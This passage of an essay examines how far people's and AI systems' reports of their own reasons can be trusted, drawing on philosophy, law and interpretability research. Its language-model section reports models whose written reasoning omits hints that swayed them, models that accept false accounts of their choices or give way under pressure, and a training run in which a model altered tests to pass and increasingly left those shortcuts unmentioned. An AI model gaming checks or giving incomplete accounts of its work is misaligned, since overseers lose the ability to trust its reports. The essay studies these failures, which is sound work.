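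Angela Smith and Nomy Arpaly don't think responsibility requires awareness. Smith argues that people are responsible for attitudes that reflect their judgements about what matters, including attitudes they never chose or noticed. A man who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't decide to forget it, but the friend may reasonably take it as a sign of how much he cares. Similarly, Helen's readiness to discount a master's degree when Imran holds it may reflect a judgement about people like Imran, whatever she sincerely says about equality. Others can ask her to justify it and criticise her if she can't.

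Smith's verdict depends on what kind of state the bias is. If it is a mere association, like thinking of pepper on hearing "salt", it doesn't express any judgement and Helen has nothing to justify. One way to find out would be to give her good evidence that her low expectations are mistaken, which should weaken a judgement. If the evidence didn't change her bias, but a few weeks of seeing pleasant pictures paired with names like Imran's made it fade, it would look much more like an association.

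Arpaly's favourite example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, though he doesn't realise it. Helen could be the opposite case, someone who believes she is being fair while failing to respond to Imran's claim to a fair hearing.

But Arpaly also distinguishes prejudice from an honest mistake. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she describes Solomon, a boy from an isolated farming village who believes that women can't think abstractly. He has met no woman who studies anything abstract and has read no book that would correct him, so his belief shows ignorance rather than ill will. If he goes to university, meets plenty of capable women and still believes it, ignorance no longer excuses him. The finding that people interpret evidence to suit their beliefs rather than their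 wishes might therefore excuse Helen a little, if it extends to hiring. It won't excuse her much if she has worked with good managers from Imran's ethnic group for ten years.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it, which they call a mechanism, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. When that mechanism operates, she must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to others, including some moral reasons, and there must be at least one possible situation in which it would lead her to act differently because she had good reason to.

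Helen passes this test easily. If the experience score is years divided by ten, her skewed weights put Imran ahead of Daniel once Imran has more than about 6.3 years' experience, 16 months more than he has now. She responds to his qualifications but holds him to a higher standard. An experiment that Jack Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner published in 2000 suggests that some real decisions follow this pattern. Participants preferred white candidates to Black ones only when the candidates' qualifications were ambiguous.

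The case would be different if Helen's judgement registered nothing about a candidate once she had seen his name. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is less clear about the actual case. Her ordinary weighing of CVs responds to reasons, but the association that skewed it may not, and they offer no general rule for deciding which of these is "the mechanism". They also require that a person has taken responsibility for the mechanism by coming to see herself as a fair target of blame for what it produces. Helen has surely done that for her professional judgement, but probably not for a bias she has never noticed.

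On Doris's account, Helen's ignorance alone doesn't remove her agency, because agency depends on whether her behaviour expresses her values. But he also holds that a cause of someone's behaviour can defeat the claim that she exercised agency if she wouldn't have counted it as a reason had she known about it. If Helen would be appalled to learn that ethnicity had decided her choice, then on Friday she wasn't exercising the kind of agency that makes people responsible. If she would shrug and say that customers prefer a familiar face, the bias expresses her values and she is responsible for it. It seems right that the better person has the better excuse, but this account makes responsibility depend heavily on a reaction that nobody has seen yet.

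Doris proposes conversation as a remedy for self-ignorance. Helen's manager might ask why experience counted for so much this time when it didn't last month. Even Helen's false explanation may do some good. Jefferson discusses an example from the philosopher Jesse Summers in which a man gives money to a beggar out of fear but tells himself that it is good to help people in need. He then feels some pressure to be consistent and give to the next beggar too. Similarly, if the more experienced applicant next time is from Imran's ethnic group, Helen may find it harder to pass them over because she has said that experience matters most.

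Jefferson warns that the same pressure can work in the other direction. In her example, a woman walks past a beggar in freezing rain, then sees her friend stop and give him money. She tells herself that the beggar would only have spent her money on drugs. If she wants to be consistent with that, she will give less in future. Helen might likewise defend her choice by saying that a manager has to fit in with the team, then apply that principle for years.

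Conversation also helps only if someone will object. Bortolotti reports a point from the philosopher Elly Vintiadis about a victim of domestic violence who makes excuses for her partner. Where many men beat women, the people she talks to may see nothing wrong with the excuses. Likewise, if everyone on Helen's panel shares her bias, "he has more experience" will sound convincing to all of them.

### Resentment, excuses and desert

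Imran will probably be angry if he finds out. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible consists largely in such feelings. People resent others who show them ill will or indifference, and they give up that resentment for two different kinds of reason. An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "she was pushed", shows that the act didn't involve the attitude it seemed to. "He's only a child" exempts the child from resentment more generally, because he can't yet take part in ordinary adult relationships.

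Helen isn't exempt from blame, but she can plead that she didn't realise she was biased. If Imran believes her, he has reason to be less angry with her than with a recruiter who threw his application away on sight. But ignorance excuses her only if it wasn't itself a kind of indifference. If her company had shown her figures about her past decisions and she had ignored them, Imran could resent that. It also matters to him whether she responds with an apology and a second interview, which would suggest good will, or with a curt letter about the strength of the field.

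Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that Helen deserves blame on any of these grounds. They mean desert in the basic sense, where a person deserves blame or punishment just because of what she did, whether or not any good comes of it. Pereboom first imagines neuroscientists controlling a man's reasoning so that he decides, for selfish reasons, to commit a murder. Most people think the man isn't to blame. Pereboom then changes the case step by step, until an ordinary upbringing and a deterministic world have replaced the neuroscientists, and argues that no step makes enough difference for the man to deserve blame. Caruso also stresses luck. Helen didn't choose the society where she picked up her associations, or the abilities she might have used to resist them.

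Their verdict about basic desert would be the same whatever Helen learned about her own motives, and even if she had noticed the bias and acted on it gladly. Compatibilists reject one step or another of the argument, often arguing that a person who responds to reasons is responsible even if someone else arranged for her to be that way. Pereboom thinks people would have basic desert if they caused their own decisions in a way that earlier events did not determine, but he sees no good evidence that they do.

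Pereboom and Caruso would still want the company to act. It can take Helen off the panel until she has changed how she works, and it can offer Imran another interview. These measures protect later applicants and repair some of the damage, so they don't depend on whether she deserves to suffer. For a sceptic about desert, the most useful research is on how to reduce biased decisions, including whether committing to criteria in advance works in real companies.

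### When a defendant says he wasn't acting

Criminal courts often have to judge a person's claim about their own mind when that person has a strong reason to lie. In *Hill v Baxter*, an English case from 1958, a driver like the one at the red light passed a halt sign at a junction and hit a car. He said he remembered nothing of the approach. The magistrates acquitted him, but a higher court told them to convict. Losing the memory of an event doesn't prove that a person was unconscious during it, and the driver had offered no evidence of illness besides his own word.

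The driver's defence was automatism, meaning that his body moved without his mind controlling it, as in a seizure or a reflex. Criminal offences normally require a voluntary act, so a complete lack of control can lead to an acquittal. The judges gave the example of a driver who cannot control his car because a swarm of bees is attacking him.

The defence of automatism is narrow. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a lorry driver who had drifted onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. A psychologist testified that long, monotonous roads can put drivers into a trance-like state in which they steer but are barely aware of what is ahead. The court held that this wasn't automatism, because the defence requires a total loss of voluntary control and the driver still had some control. A purely automatic process in the dual-process sense therefore doesn't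 count as automatism in law, since the defence would then cover ordinary absent-minded driving.

English courts treat the defendant's account of automatism as a starting point. In *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Denning said that a man's own evidence would rarely be enough to raise the issue without medical evidence about the cause. If the defence produces enough evidence, the prosecution has to disprove automatism beyond reasonable doubt. If the cause is a disease of the mind, which English law defines broadly enough to include epilepsy, the defendant has to rely on the insanity defence instead.

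Canada has stricter rules of proof. In *R v Stone* (1999), its Supreme Court held that defendants must show they probably acted involuntarily, and must bring expert evidence. Judges also consider what bystanders saw, whether the defendant has a history of similar episodes and whether he had a motive. Similar evidence supported Kenneth Parks's claim that he was asleep in 1987 when he drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. Sleepwalking ran in his family, recordings of his brain activity during sleep were abnormal, and he had been on good terms with the victims. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 1992.

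A driver who was asleep when he crashed can still be guilty, because he will usually have felt tired beforehand and could have stopped. By the same reasoning, Helen is indirectly responsible on Levy's view if she ignored a warning about her bias.

However, she could not plead automatism, because she voluntarily read the CVs, compared them and signed a recommendation. Her case would normally go to an employment tribunal rather than a criminal court, and her sincerity would not protect the company there. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), Lord Nicholls said that a tribunal may conclude that race was the reason an employer rejected an applicant, even if the employer genuinely believes that it had nothing to do with the decision. Under the Equality Act 2010, once Imran has established facts that point to discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. Helen's explanation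 is part of its evidence, but her scores for the last 20 pairs of candidates would probably be more persuasive.

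## Language models that explain their own answers

An employment tribunal can compare Helen's explanation with her past decisions, but nobody can go back and watch her weigh the two CVs. Researchers can come closer to that with a language model, an AI system trained to continue text and usually trained further to converse and act. They can record the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, change part of that activity and run the same question again. They can then check the model's own explanation against what they find.

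Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a check of this kind on a simple sum. The AI company's researchers looked at how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer. It combined something near 36 with something near 60 and arrived at roughly 92.
- The other dealt only with the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

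The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model apparently had not used this method, which is the one schools teach.

The researchers could see the difference because they had broken the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each become active for something recognisable. To learn a feature's role in adding numbers, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated it. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They then traced how features strengthened or weakened later ones, through to the answer.

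A map like this could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by altering the features. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in some unexpected places, such as when the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1995). When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model answered 1998 instead.

Even on short questions, the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and its tools may introduce patterns that are not in the model. The model might have carried a 1 in the part the researchers missed. But they found no sign of carrying, and the two routes they did find are enough to produce the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class the model's account as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, because although the part about 6 and 9 is roughly right, the rest describes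 steps for which there is no evidence.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without any such guide. If so, its explanation came from a shared theory of how such things are done, as Nisbett and Wilson thought their shoppers' explanations did. On a more charitable reading, the model was answering "How did you get that?" as a request for a method that the reader could follow. Carrying the 1 is a good answer to that request, but it isn't a report of what the model itself did.

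### Written reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can contribute to the answer. To find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model might write that the long side is 13 centimetres, then add that to the other two sides to get 30.

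Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that in fact produced the answer. This is a safer word here than "confabulation", which has to be sincere, because it is unclear what sincerity would be in a model. Barez and his co-authors divide faithfulness into four requirements, which the triangle can illustrate:

- Each step has to matter. If the model would still answer 30 after writing that the long side is 20, that step did no work.
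- The answer has to depend on the reasoning. Suppose someone slips the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" into the question, and the model answers 32 without mentioning the line. Its own steps didn't produce that answer.
- The reasoning has to include every factor that was critical, though not every internal computation.
- The steps have to be sound, for example logically correct. This is an odd requirement, as Barez and colleagues half concede, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound too.

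The best-known tests check whether a model's explanation leaves out a factor that influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, models usually chose the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

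The stocking study used the same logic but couldn't show which participants' choices had changed. A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and the model has no memory of the first attempt. The researcher can therefore tell whether the hint changed a particular answer, allowing for some randomness in the model's output.

The low rates still need careful interpretation. Barez and his co-authors mention Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. Leaving out a cause is also different from inventing one. A student who glimpses her neighbour's answer and then writes out her own working has omitted something important, but the working may also have helped her reach the answer.

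Tracing features can sometimes separate these possibilities. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step it described, taking the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation of which they found no trace. When they added a hint that the answer to a similar problem was 4, the model worked backwards, giving the cosine as 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Evans and Wason's participants did much the same in the card puzzle.

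Sometimes the text of a model's chain of thought is enough to show that it is incomplete. Barez and his co-authors describe a model that calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Its final answer was right, so the written steps can't be a complete account of how the model reached it. The researchers also used another AI model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 relied on the text as an account of what the model was computing, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

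### Swapped answers, for people and for models

Developers train many language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiment to these choices and then gave models a version of the same test. The 50 human participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and had to justify half of their choices. On four trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that identified it as their choice.

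Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91 per cent, slightly more than people had missed with faces in 2005. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected at all. But what the participants wrote suggests that they knew more than this figure implies:

| What the justification was about | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 |
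| The answer on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific enough to trace | 71 |

Only the 42 person-and-swap pairs in the third row are clear cases of someone explaining a choice they had not made. In one, a participant had picked a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In the 69 pairs in the second row, participants wrote about the content of an answer that was no longer in front of them, so they apparently remembered and reported what they had liked about it. Among justifications from participants who did not object to the swap, 62 per cent of those Wu could trace to either answer fitted the original choice.

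Nine participants who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, much as Grassi's participants identified swaps that they had let pass. Wu replies that the distinction between not noticing and not objecting doesn't matter to developers, who see only what annotators submit, but it does matter to anyone asking what the annotators knew about themselves. Many annotators may also have had hardly any preference to remember, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs 56 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50.

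Wu tested fifteen models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons. The experimenter then replied in a friendly tone as though the model had chosen the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4 and 33 per cent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised the same answer for directly addressing the user's request after the experimenter treated it as the model's choice.

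Catching a false attribution doesn't require introspection, since any stranger with the transcript could have caught every one. Each of the nine models still had its earlier choice and reasons in the text it was processing, whereas the annotators could not scroll back. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models know themselves better than people do.

Wu also ran a version in which the model first gave only a letter, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still rejected the false account almost every time, and acceptance fell in one model. Wu infers that some models had been checking the experimenter's words against their own written reasons, while others went back to the original answers. The models that failed still had their chosen letter in context, but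 they gave it less weight than the experimenter's remark, especially when their preference seemed weak.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. The experimenter correctly named the model's choice, but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91 per cent across thirteen models. (A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two.) Giving way doesn't in itself show a failure of self-knowledge, because someone who changes her mind when asked to reconsider hasn't forgotten what she chose. But it does make models' reports about themselves unreliable under leading questions.

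### Planting a pattern and asking about it

To test a model for introspection, researchers have to change something inside it that leaves no trace in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with a method called concept injection. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, counts a model's report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. A model's statement that it is a neural network fails the second condition, because the model learned to write that in training and would do so whatever its internal state. The model must also not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must in some way register the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

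A trial goes like this:

1. The researchers pick a word, such as "dust", and record the model's internal activity just before it replies to "Tell me about dust". They subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
2. They tell the model that they can plant "thoughts" in it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. As the model processes the question and replies, they add the pattern to its activity at one of the many layers through which it processes text:

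new activity = old activity + strength × pattern

4. They count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports a planted thought before mentioning the word, and names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the best models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when a pattern was planted at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect anything. Planted patterns didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its successes.

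In one failure, after the researchers planted "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The pattern had influenced its words without the model reporting it, much as the word pair "ocean–moon" had led Nisbett and Wilson's students to name Tide. When the pattern was too strong, the model lost track of the question and wrote, for example, about a speck of dust as if one were there. The model also needed to be told what to look for. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the pattern.

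These models date from 2025. Anthropic has since released much more capable ones, which could exceed 20 per cent, though greater capability does not guarantee this. The two most capable models in the comparison performed best, but among the others, success did not closely follow capability.

Another of Lindsey's experiments, on authorship, closely resembles Wegner's. When researchers inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply, the model afterwards said it was an accident. When they also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity just before that point, the model said it had meant to write the word. A matching thought just beforehand seems to affect a model much as a well-timed "swan" affected the *I Spy* students.

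Since the text was identical in both versions, the model's answer must have depended on its internal activity, as introspection requires. But the answer was false, because the researchers had written the word and planted the supposed intention afterwards. A model can therefore draw on its own internal states and still be wrong about whether it did something.

Lindsey also found some sign that models can control these states. A model told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence showed more of the aquarium pattern than one told not to think about them. Even the model told not to think about aquariums showed more of the pattern than usual.

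### Detecting that something is odd, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Both models detected planted patterns much more often than they could name them.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
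| Detected a planted pattern, best layer | 54% | 32% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 14% | 13% |
| False alarms with nothing planted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

The percentages in the first two rows exclude incoherent replies. The false-alarm counts are small, and a model that raised false alarms nearly 10 per cent of the time could still raise none in 30 trials.

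When the models guessed wrong, they named common, pleasant, concrete things, above all apples, whatever concept had been planted. If they had partly detected the concept, their wrong guesses should have been near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. When a model does name the right concept, they think it is because the planted pattern makes the model more likely to write about that concept anyway.

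Further experiments separated detection from naming. Normally, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question. Replacing "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", improved Qwen's naming by up to 18 percentage points and its detection by at most 11. Correct naming fell sharply when the researchers stopped adding the pattern before the model began its reply. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the pattern takes time to override other answers.

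This affects how to interpret Lindsey's 20 per cent. The model had to report a planted thought before naming it, so it can't have detected the thought by noticing the word in its own output. But the planted pattern was still active during the reply and could still have supplied the word. If Claude works like these two models, its statement "I detect a thought" is better evidence of introspection than "it is about dust".

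Even the evidence for detection is weaker than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald planted patterns in Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had a planted thought. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did about itself, which suggests that the pattern was just making it agree with questions of that kind. At one of the more promising settings, 29 per cent of the time Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still claimed to detect planted thoughts of its own more often than it said either of these things, so Lederman and Mahowald think that a real effect remains. That seems fair, although the effect is smaller than the first row of the table suggests.

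Some of the models' denials may also have been misleading. When something had been planted but the models answered no, the odds of "yes" against "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than when nothing was planted, and later layers then lowered them.

Separate studies provide some evidence of privileged access. Lederman and Mahowald describe a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Morris and colleagues made much the same comparison between renters and their observers and found a difference in the same direction. But Song and colleagues found that some smaller models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language.

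### Training the report

A model's reports about itself also depend on how its developers trained it. Lindsey tested some models before their developers had trained them to converse. These models often claimed to detect patterns when there were none, and overall their claims did not indicate whether anything had been planted. Lindsey also compared Anthropic's released models with variants built on the same base but trained to avoid refusing requests. Some variants raised many more false alarms, while others did better than the released versions.

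Developers could try to use this to make reports more accurate. Lederman and Mahowald cite three teams that trained models to report their internal states: Plunkett et al. (2025), Li et al. (2025), and Rivera and Africa (2026). Planted patterns would suit such training because the researcher knows the right answer. But accurate reports alone would not show that the training had worked, because a model can learn what to write about itself without consulting the state in question, as it does when it learns to call itself a neural network. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the model on states that did not occur in training and check that its report changes when the state does.

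Training can also make reports less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model takes a shortcut when it gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

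If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model mentioned slightly fewer shortcuts than before and took about four times as many without mentioning them. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, though it may not have caused the model to take more of them.

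This could happen without the model hiding anything on purpose, because training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and a shortcut is harder to penalise when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Similarly, if courts doubled the fine for drivers who admitted to being in a hurry, fewer would admit it, but people would still run red lights. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Someone who relied on the reasoning to catch shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of that run and more than one in three by the end.

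## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, changing only one thing. They can't do this with people, so they use other checks, which differ so much from case to case that the results aren't measured in the same unit.

| Case | What was reported | What researchers checked it against | How often it was wrong | Built to mislead? |
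|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Why I chose this pair | Where the chosen pairs lay, across 52 shoppers | Nearly everyone denied that position mattered, but it need have changed only about 11 choices | Yes, the pairs were identical |
| Swapped photographs | Which face I chose, and why | The experimenter's record of the choice | People let 87% of swaps pass in 2005 and 40% in a 2025 study | Yes |
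| Wrist flicks | When I became aware of wanting to move | Scalp recordings | Unknown for intentions; for sounds, group averages were up to 166 ms out | No, though the task was odd |
| Shared mouse | How far I intended the stop | Who was steering | No rate; the average rating was 52 out of 100 for forced stops and 56 for free ones | Yes |
| Open options | That I could have chosen otherwise | Nothing independent | Unknown | No, though some people first had a lesson in determinism |
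| Job applicants | Why I preferred this candidate | Choices by people who saw a matched candidate of the other sex | Unknown for individuals; the original bias did not replicate | Partly, since researchers hid what they were varying |
| Language models | How I reached the answer | Internal activity, or the same question without a hint | Two models left out the hint about 61% and 75% of the time | Yes for the hints, no for the sum |

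We can't use these figures to judge which kinds of report are most reliable, because a missed swap, a tenth of a second and a mark on a scale aren't comparable, and the highest error rates come from situations that researchers designed to produce errors. Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes and films without trying to mislead them, and people's reports of what had mattered were mostly accurate. But errors also occur when nobody tries to cause them. More than half of those same people were wrong about the method they had used to choose, and Claude wrongly claimed that it had carried the 1 without anyone tricking it.

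### Which reports go wrong

People are seldom wrong about what they did if the description is simple enough. Every shopper knew which pair of stockings she had picked. The people who accepted a swapped photograph are an exception, though many of them may just not have remembered a stranger's face clearly. Mistakes are more likely when the description includes facts that the agent can't see. For example, a helper may know that she is holding a boy's hand but not that she is accusing his father.

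Errors about who did something also happen mostly in unusual circumstances, such as when two people push one mouse. Even then, participants gave middling answers rather than confident wrong ones. Reports of when a decision happened are imprecise, but as far as anyone can tell only by fractions of a second, which matters only when something depends on a margin that small.

Reports of reasons fail most noticeably, and they often combine two claims. Helen correctly says that she cared about experience, but she also wrongly implies that she would have preferred Daniel whatever his name was. The second claim is about what would have happened in different circumstances, and someone who chooses only once never sees the comparison that would test it. The people who chose between homes 100 times saw many such comparisons, as did their observers, who did fairly well without any introspection.

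As a rough rule, first-person reports get less trustworthy the more they imply about what would have happened if things had been different. The extreme case is "I could have done otherwise". If it means "with everything up to that moment exactly the same", nobody can ever observe the comparison. The rule doesn't explain why people also seem to be bad at judging when an urge occurred, which involves no such comparison.

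### How much "I meant to" is worth

Errors that experimenters engineered still matter, but we can't assume from them that people are wrong just as often in everyday life. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that Nora agrees to press a key whenever she likes, while experimenters sometimes make her finger twitch with a magnetic pulse. They time the pulses for moments when she is probably thinking of pressing. Of 1,000 presses, 500 are hers and 500 come from the pulses. Suppose she says "I meant to" after 90 per cent of her own presses and, because of the clever timing, after 60 per cent of the others. That makes 450 true reports and 300 false ones:

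P(she meant to, given that she says so) = 450 / (450 + 300) = 0.60

Anyone who knew about the set-up would have put the chance at 50 per cent before she spoke, so her word raises it by only ten percentage points.

Now Nora is back at her desk, where she presses "send" 1,000 times over a few months. She means to on 950 occasions, and the other 50 are slips. Nobody is timing the slips to match her thoughts, so suppose she says "I meant to" after only 10 per cent of them. That makes 855 true reports and 5 false ones:

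P(she meant to, given that she says so) = 855 / (855 + 5) = 0.994

When she left the laboratory, the number of her presses that were unintended changed, and so did how often an unintended press seemed intended to her. The experimenters had set the first number and done their best to raise the second, so we can't use their 60 per cent figure to judge how far to trust her at her desk.

But 99.4 per cent accuracy does not show much self-knowledge, because someone who never asked her and assumed that she meant every press would be right 95 per cent of the time. If she were as easy to fool at her desk as in the laboratory, her reports would still be right 855 times out of 885, or 96.6 per cent of the time.

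The difference matters when there is real doubt. Suppose Nora copies the whole company into an email, the email is very well received, and she says she meant to copy everyone. Her boss thinks it's as likely as not that she hit the wrong key.

| Situation | "I meant to" after an unintended press | Confidence before she speaks | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with pulses | 60% | 50% | 60% |
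| Desk, seldom fooled | 10% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Desk, easily fooled | 60% | 95% | 96.6% |
| Doubtful email, seldom fooled | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Doubtful email, easily fooled | 60% | 50% | 60% |

How much her boss should believe her depends almost entirely on the second column, and none of the seven cases measures that number for ordinary slips. Researchers could estimate it by having typists copy a text and asking them, right after some of the wrong letters, whether they had meant to type them. Without such an estimate, the fact that people are usually right when they say "I meant to" is poor evidence that they can tell whether they meant to, because people usually do mean to do what they do.

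### Reading oneself as one reads others

Peter Carruthers's theory would explain why agents and strangers so often make the same mistakes. *First-person Folk Psychology* (De Bruin, 2016) describes it as the view that people work out what they themselves think or want with the same mechanism they use for everyone else. The mechanism has only sensory evidence. For other people, this is mostly their behavior and situation. For oneself, it also includes inner speech, mental images and bodily sensations. A passenger can see the van in the mirror and the driver's foot on the accelerator. The driver can also feel her shoulders tighten and hear herself think "he's very close". She will usually know more about her own mind than the passenger does, but she doesn't have a different kind of access to it.

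The readers of *Rabbit, Run* fit this theory well, since people who had never seen the crucial passage predicted the readers' mistaken reports almost exactly. P.S. fits it too, because his left hemisphere explained his left hand's choice much as a bystander might have. Wegner's account of the feeling of will applies a similar idea to movement, and people may arrive at their W times in much the same way.

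The choices of homes and films look like the best evidence against Carruthers' theory. For homes, the choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as their observers' reports did, and for films about five times as much. But Carruthers can reply that the choosers had access to their own inner speech. A woman who has thought "ugh, that kitchen" 30 times has excellent evidence that kitchens matter to her, and her observer has none of it. To refute Carruthers, researchers would have to show that people can accurately report something that left no trace in inner speech, imagery or feeling. It's hard to see how they could be sure there was no trace, which makes the theory hard to refute but also hard to test.

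Baars (2009), in *Is feeling pain just mindreading?*, objects that Carruthers's theory doesn't explain when self-interpretation gets things right. Constructed knowledge can be accurate, as well-supported scientific theories are, and Baars thinks people's knowledge of their own pain clearly is. Pain is an awkward example, because Carruthers's claim is about attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and he counts sensations as part of the evidence people can use. But the general objection is fair. If people interpret themselves, the theory should predict that they do better with better evidence, and this requires saying in advance what counts as good evidence. The rough rule about comparisons might be a start.

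### Inner access with limits

On another view, people do have a special way of knowing their own minds, but it reaches only some things. Bayne draws a distinction that helps to show which. Discriminating an experience means singling it out from the others one is having, while categorising it means recognising what sort of experience it is. Someone can, for example, pick out a speck in the sky without realising that it is a bird. Bayne thinks it very plausible that a person can at least discriminate any experience that is really hers, but sees much less reason to think she must be able to categorise it.

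This fits the disagreement about freedom. Campbell and Mill may both have been able to identify the experience of choosing, and at least one of them may have misclassified it. It also fits Libet's students, who could presumably notice an urge without being able to tell when it occurred.

Bayne also has a more speculative proposal about why some experiences are harder to introspect than others. If you judge that you are experiencing a red tomato, you are normally also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of you. Bayne calls the first judgement "scaffolded" by the second. A "freestanding" judgement has no matching judgement about the outside world. A driver who says that she feels her foot pressing the pedal is also ready to say that her foot is pressing the pedal. If she says that her choice felt undetermined, it's less obvious which everyday judgement scaffolds that one.

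All this concerns experiences, whereas the worst errors in the table concern causes. A defender of inner access therefore has to say which parts of a decision people can introspect on. The results for homes and films suggest that people know a good deal about how much each consideration counted, but rather less about how they combined them. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can introspect on the lower-level processes at all. Presumably people can't introspect on the influence of a garment's position on a table either.

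Defenders risk drawing the limits of introspection after seeing the results, so that they count every success as evidence of access and every failure as evidence of a limit. The wide variation in accuracy between participants makes this worse, because it would be odd if a given mental process were simply open or closed to introspection.

Morris and colleagues suggest a stronger test. Earlier research found that subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the features of an option. An experimenter could use a cue whose effect nobody would guess beforehand, then ask people how their way of choosing had changed. If they answered correctly, general theories about how people choose couldn't explain their success.

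### Reports that help to make themselves true

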